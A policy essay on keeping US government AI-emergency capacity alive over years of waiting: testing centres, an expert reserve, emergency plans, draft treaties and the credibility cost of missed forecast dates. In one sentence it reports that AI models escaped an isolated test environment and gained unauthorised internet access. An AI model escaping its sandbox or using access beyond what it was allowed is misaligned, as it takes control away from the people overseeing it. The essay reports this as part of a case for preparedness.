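Testing new models provides regular work and builds contacts before a crisis. There had been too little testing when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026. According to IFP, a think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to the model weeks later.

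The National Security Agency (NSA) now has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Having two bodies provides some insurance in case one closes. If h and c are both 0.1 and the bodies close independently, the chance that at least one is working when needed is 67%, compared with 50% for a single body. The real gain is probably smaller, because one president could weaken both.

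Staff's daily work also has to resemble what they would do in an emergency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. The test is useful, but it gives staff no practice at judging from a company's records whether its research is speeding up. The centre could add a quarterly review of how much research AI does at each company. Investigating AI-assisted cyberattacks would give staff practice in working quickly with other agencies.

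Temporary bodies avoid decay only because they shut down before it sets in. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its findings will be of little use in 2031 unless a permanent agency has the job of acting on them.

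### Experts on call

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) proposed a national reserve of AI experts who would keep their ordinary jobs and join the government for short periods in a crisis. Employing hundreds of them permanently would cost too much, and the people who work on the newest systems usually know them best. But even the faster federal hiring routes take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. Reservists would therefore get their clearances in advance and train together regularly. They would also have job protection like that of military reservists.

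This is a form of warm capacity, because companies and universities would pay to keep the experts' skills current, but the experts' connection to the government would decay. Suppose a reserve starts with 200 people and loses 15% of its remaining members each year as they take conflicting jobs, lose interest or let their clearances lapse. If nobody recruits replacements, 89 remain after five years. Keeping the reserve at full strength would mean clearing about 30 new people a year, a small expense that a budget office could easily cut.

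The idea has since become policy, at least on paper. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days from 5 June to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The memorandum depends on available appropriations, and a later president could rescind it, as it rescinded a Biden administration memorandum. *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, by the AI policy group ARI, calls the reserve the least durable of several recent efforts to recruit technical staff. ARI wants Congress to establish it in the annual defence law.

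Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and points to practical problems such as clearance delays. A national commission had already urged the government to create a National Reserve Digital Corps in 2021 (The Well News, *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*). More recently, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asked Congress for a part-time technology reserve. Support from both a group close to Trump and nonpartisan researchers may help the idea outlast this administration, although broad agreement didn't save Sweden's civil defence.

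Regular small call-ups are probably the best way to maintain a reserve. If each member spent two weeks a year testing models or investigating cyberattacks, agencies would find out who was still available and would have a reason to defend the programme. The reserve also needs a stable place in government. The institute suggests the White House and the Department of Energy, among other places, but the pandemic office's history is a strong argument against the White House.

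The availability of reservists is a harder problem. In an intelligence explosion, AI companies would need their best researchers more than ever, and the institute expects some employers to resist lending them. The best-informed reservists might work for the company under investigation. Academics and non-profit staff would have fewer conflicts of interest but would often know less about the newest systems.

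### Emergency plans and ready-made agreements

The government experience that a preparedness plan draws on can disappear quickly. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company whose new AI was speeding up its research tenfold. Some employees were alarmed but didn't know whom in government to tell. The paper's proposed remedies included a hotline staffed by AI specialists, inspectors stationed inside companies, and an emergency unit. It cited the White House pandemic office as one example of the government's experience with such work, but about a year later that office had no staff left.

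The government also lost some of its legal powers. President Biden's 2023 order had used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on powerful models. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Most of the Act lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. This also weakened CNAS's proposal, which called for officials to plan for compulsory reporting in case companies stopped sharing information voluntarily, and named the Act as one of the strongest tools available.

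Part of the danger appeared during the wait. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, the first publicly known case of its kind, according to CNAS.

Inspectors are the part of the 2024 plan most likely to survive five uneventful years, because they would have work to do every day. A separate hotline that hardly ever rang would be an obvious target for budget cuts. It would last longer if staff who already answer calls about cyberattacks also ran it, and the emergency unit could similarly be part of the testing centre.

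Plans need exercises to stay usable. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's government co-hosted in spring 2025. A single day can reveal gaps in a plan, but keeping officials in practice would take short drills every few months and one larger exercise a year to test coordination with companies. CNAS also wants a formal review after each real incident, so that planners can learn between exercises.

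International agreements are easier to keep ready. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that governments should draft them beforehand because crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to the gases known as HFCs. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree. For AI, Chatham House suggests settling an agreement's core duties early, dividing the rest into modules that suit different crises, and choosing "red lines" that would trigger particular protocols if crossed.

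A draft needs no staff on standby, so it could easily survive five quiet years in a file, but the people who understand it may no longer be around. Governments could give each draft a named owner and a fixed date for revision. Similarly, NSPM-11 requires agencies to review their AI guidance every year. Revising the drafts would also keep negotiators from different countries in contact.

The testing institutes that would supply the technical advice still need money, as Chatham House acknowledges. Governments could follow the example of the oil-stock agreement and promise one another to maintain a minimum number of trained testers.

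### When a predicted date passes

Putting a date on a danger can attract attention to it, but the warning may look false once the date passes. I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists this among many similar failed predictions. The site collects wrong forecasts, so it can't show how often forecasters are right.

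*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the best-known recent date. It describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note to say so in November 2025, though many people will remember only the title.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the group, have since checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026. At 65%, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo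 expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, before counting AI's own help with research. A forecast can therefore miss its date by a year or two and still describe the danger fairly well.

Critics worry about the damage to trust. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that exaggerated warnings made AI companies more powerful and may have cost the world time to prepare. He fears that people will ignore the warning when human-level AI does arrive. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people who focus on AI catastrophe should pause and reconsider if 2028 feels basically like 2025. Valentine worried that the community would keep saying AGI was just around the corner, however much time passed.

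One forum reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accepts that predicting AGI too early will damage credibility somewhat. It argues that even a 10% chance of AGI justifies the work, and that experts who call AGI "unlikely" under current methods may well put the chance at least that high. This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show how to keep the trust of a legislator who remembers a predicted date that passed without AGI.

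Recent evidence also weakens the claim that forecasters generally exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, while company leaders expected slightly too much. But forecasters who predict AI's abilities well may not predict its effects well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have done much worse on politics, which will partly determine how governments respond.

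Nobody has measured how missing a predicted AI date affects official trust, and the evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. Some public distrust already exists, so missed dates can't have caused it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blames poor communication, such as burying a warning of extinction under dry qualifications.

An uneventful wait should make people somewhat less worried about the near future. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a fast world, where the yearly rate h is 0.3, and a slow one, where it is 0.02, for a combined rate of 16%. After five quiet years, the chance of being in the fast world falls to about 20%, and the combined rate to about 7.5%. A legislator therefore has good reason to become about half as worried, but not to stop worrying altogether.

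The case for preparing can still hold after that change if it rests on costs and probabilities instead of a date. At a 7.5% yearly chance of an intelligence explosion, CNAS's $59.2 million budget is worth paying if a ready centre would reduce the harm by about $800 million. At 2%, the centre would have to reduce it by about $3 billion, still only around 0.01% of the American economy's yearly output. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes another argument that doesn't depend on a particular year. In her first Substack post, she points out that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim, but even forecasts now considered long would leave governments little time.

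Advocates could also state in advance what would change their minds. They might ask for more money if AI takes over a specified share of research work, and less if progress stalls for several years. A quiet 2028 would then be an outcome they had planned for. Valentine's proposal has this advantage, although its phrase "basically like today" is too vague to settle an argument.

### The case against building to last

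Some researchers think the event is too close for slow institutional decay to matter. According to Wennerberg, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". If danger is that close, drafting a levy that starts in 2029 is a poor use of officials' limited time.

The survival calculation partly supports this objection, since durability adds least when the wait is short. Delay is also riskier in that case. If a law takes two years to pass, there is a 45% chance that the event comes first when h is 0.3, compared with 4% when h is 0.02. Governments should therefore begin by executive order and seek a law at the same time. Most of the useful steps, such as testing models and giving experts security clearances, help immediately, so governments can take them without choosing between planning for a short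 wait and planning for a long one.

Plans may also be obsolete before anyone needs them. The 2024 emergency paper described its imagined AI partly by ratings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk scales. A government plan that relied on those scales could fail whenever a company revised them. Planners can instead specify what an AI can do and review that definition every year. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* notes that past presidents could foresee many of the trends behind major crises but failed to plan for their hardest forms. Writing even an imperfect plan for a severe case at least makes officials decide who would be in charge.

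The danger that industry will capture a permanent body is more serious. CNAS itself says that CAISSI's success depends on good relations with developers, because developers share information voluntarily. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company can have good reasons to want competent testers, but a centre that could lose access to the companies it tests has reason to avoid offending them. A compulsory levy wouldn't solve this by itself. The centre would also need a legal right to see internal models and records, a duty to publish what it safely can, and auditors with no ties to the industry.

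Congress could give an agency an expiry date to keep it from becoming entrenched once it is outdated, but this would also make a useful agency less durable. If Congress had to renew the agency every five years and did so four times out of five, the requirement would add about 0.045 to the yearly closure rate. For an agency with a yearly closure rate of c = 0.03 and a threat with a yearly arrival rate of h = 0.02, the chance of being ready would fall from 40% to 21%. A safer rule would require an independent review every five years but let the agency continue unless Congress voted to change or close it.
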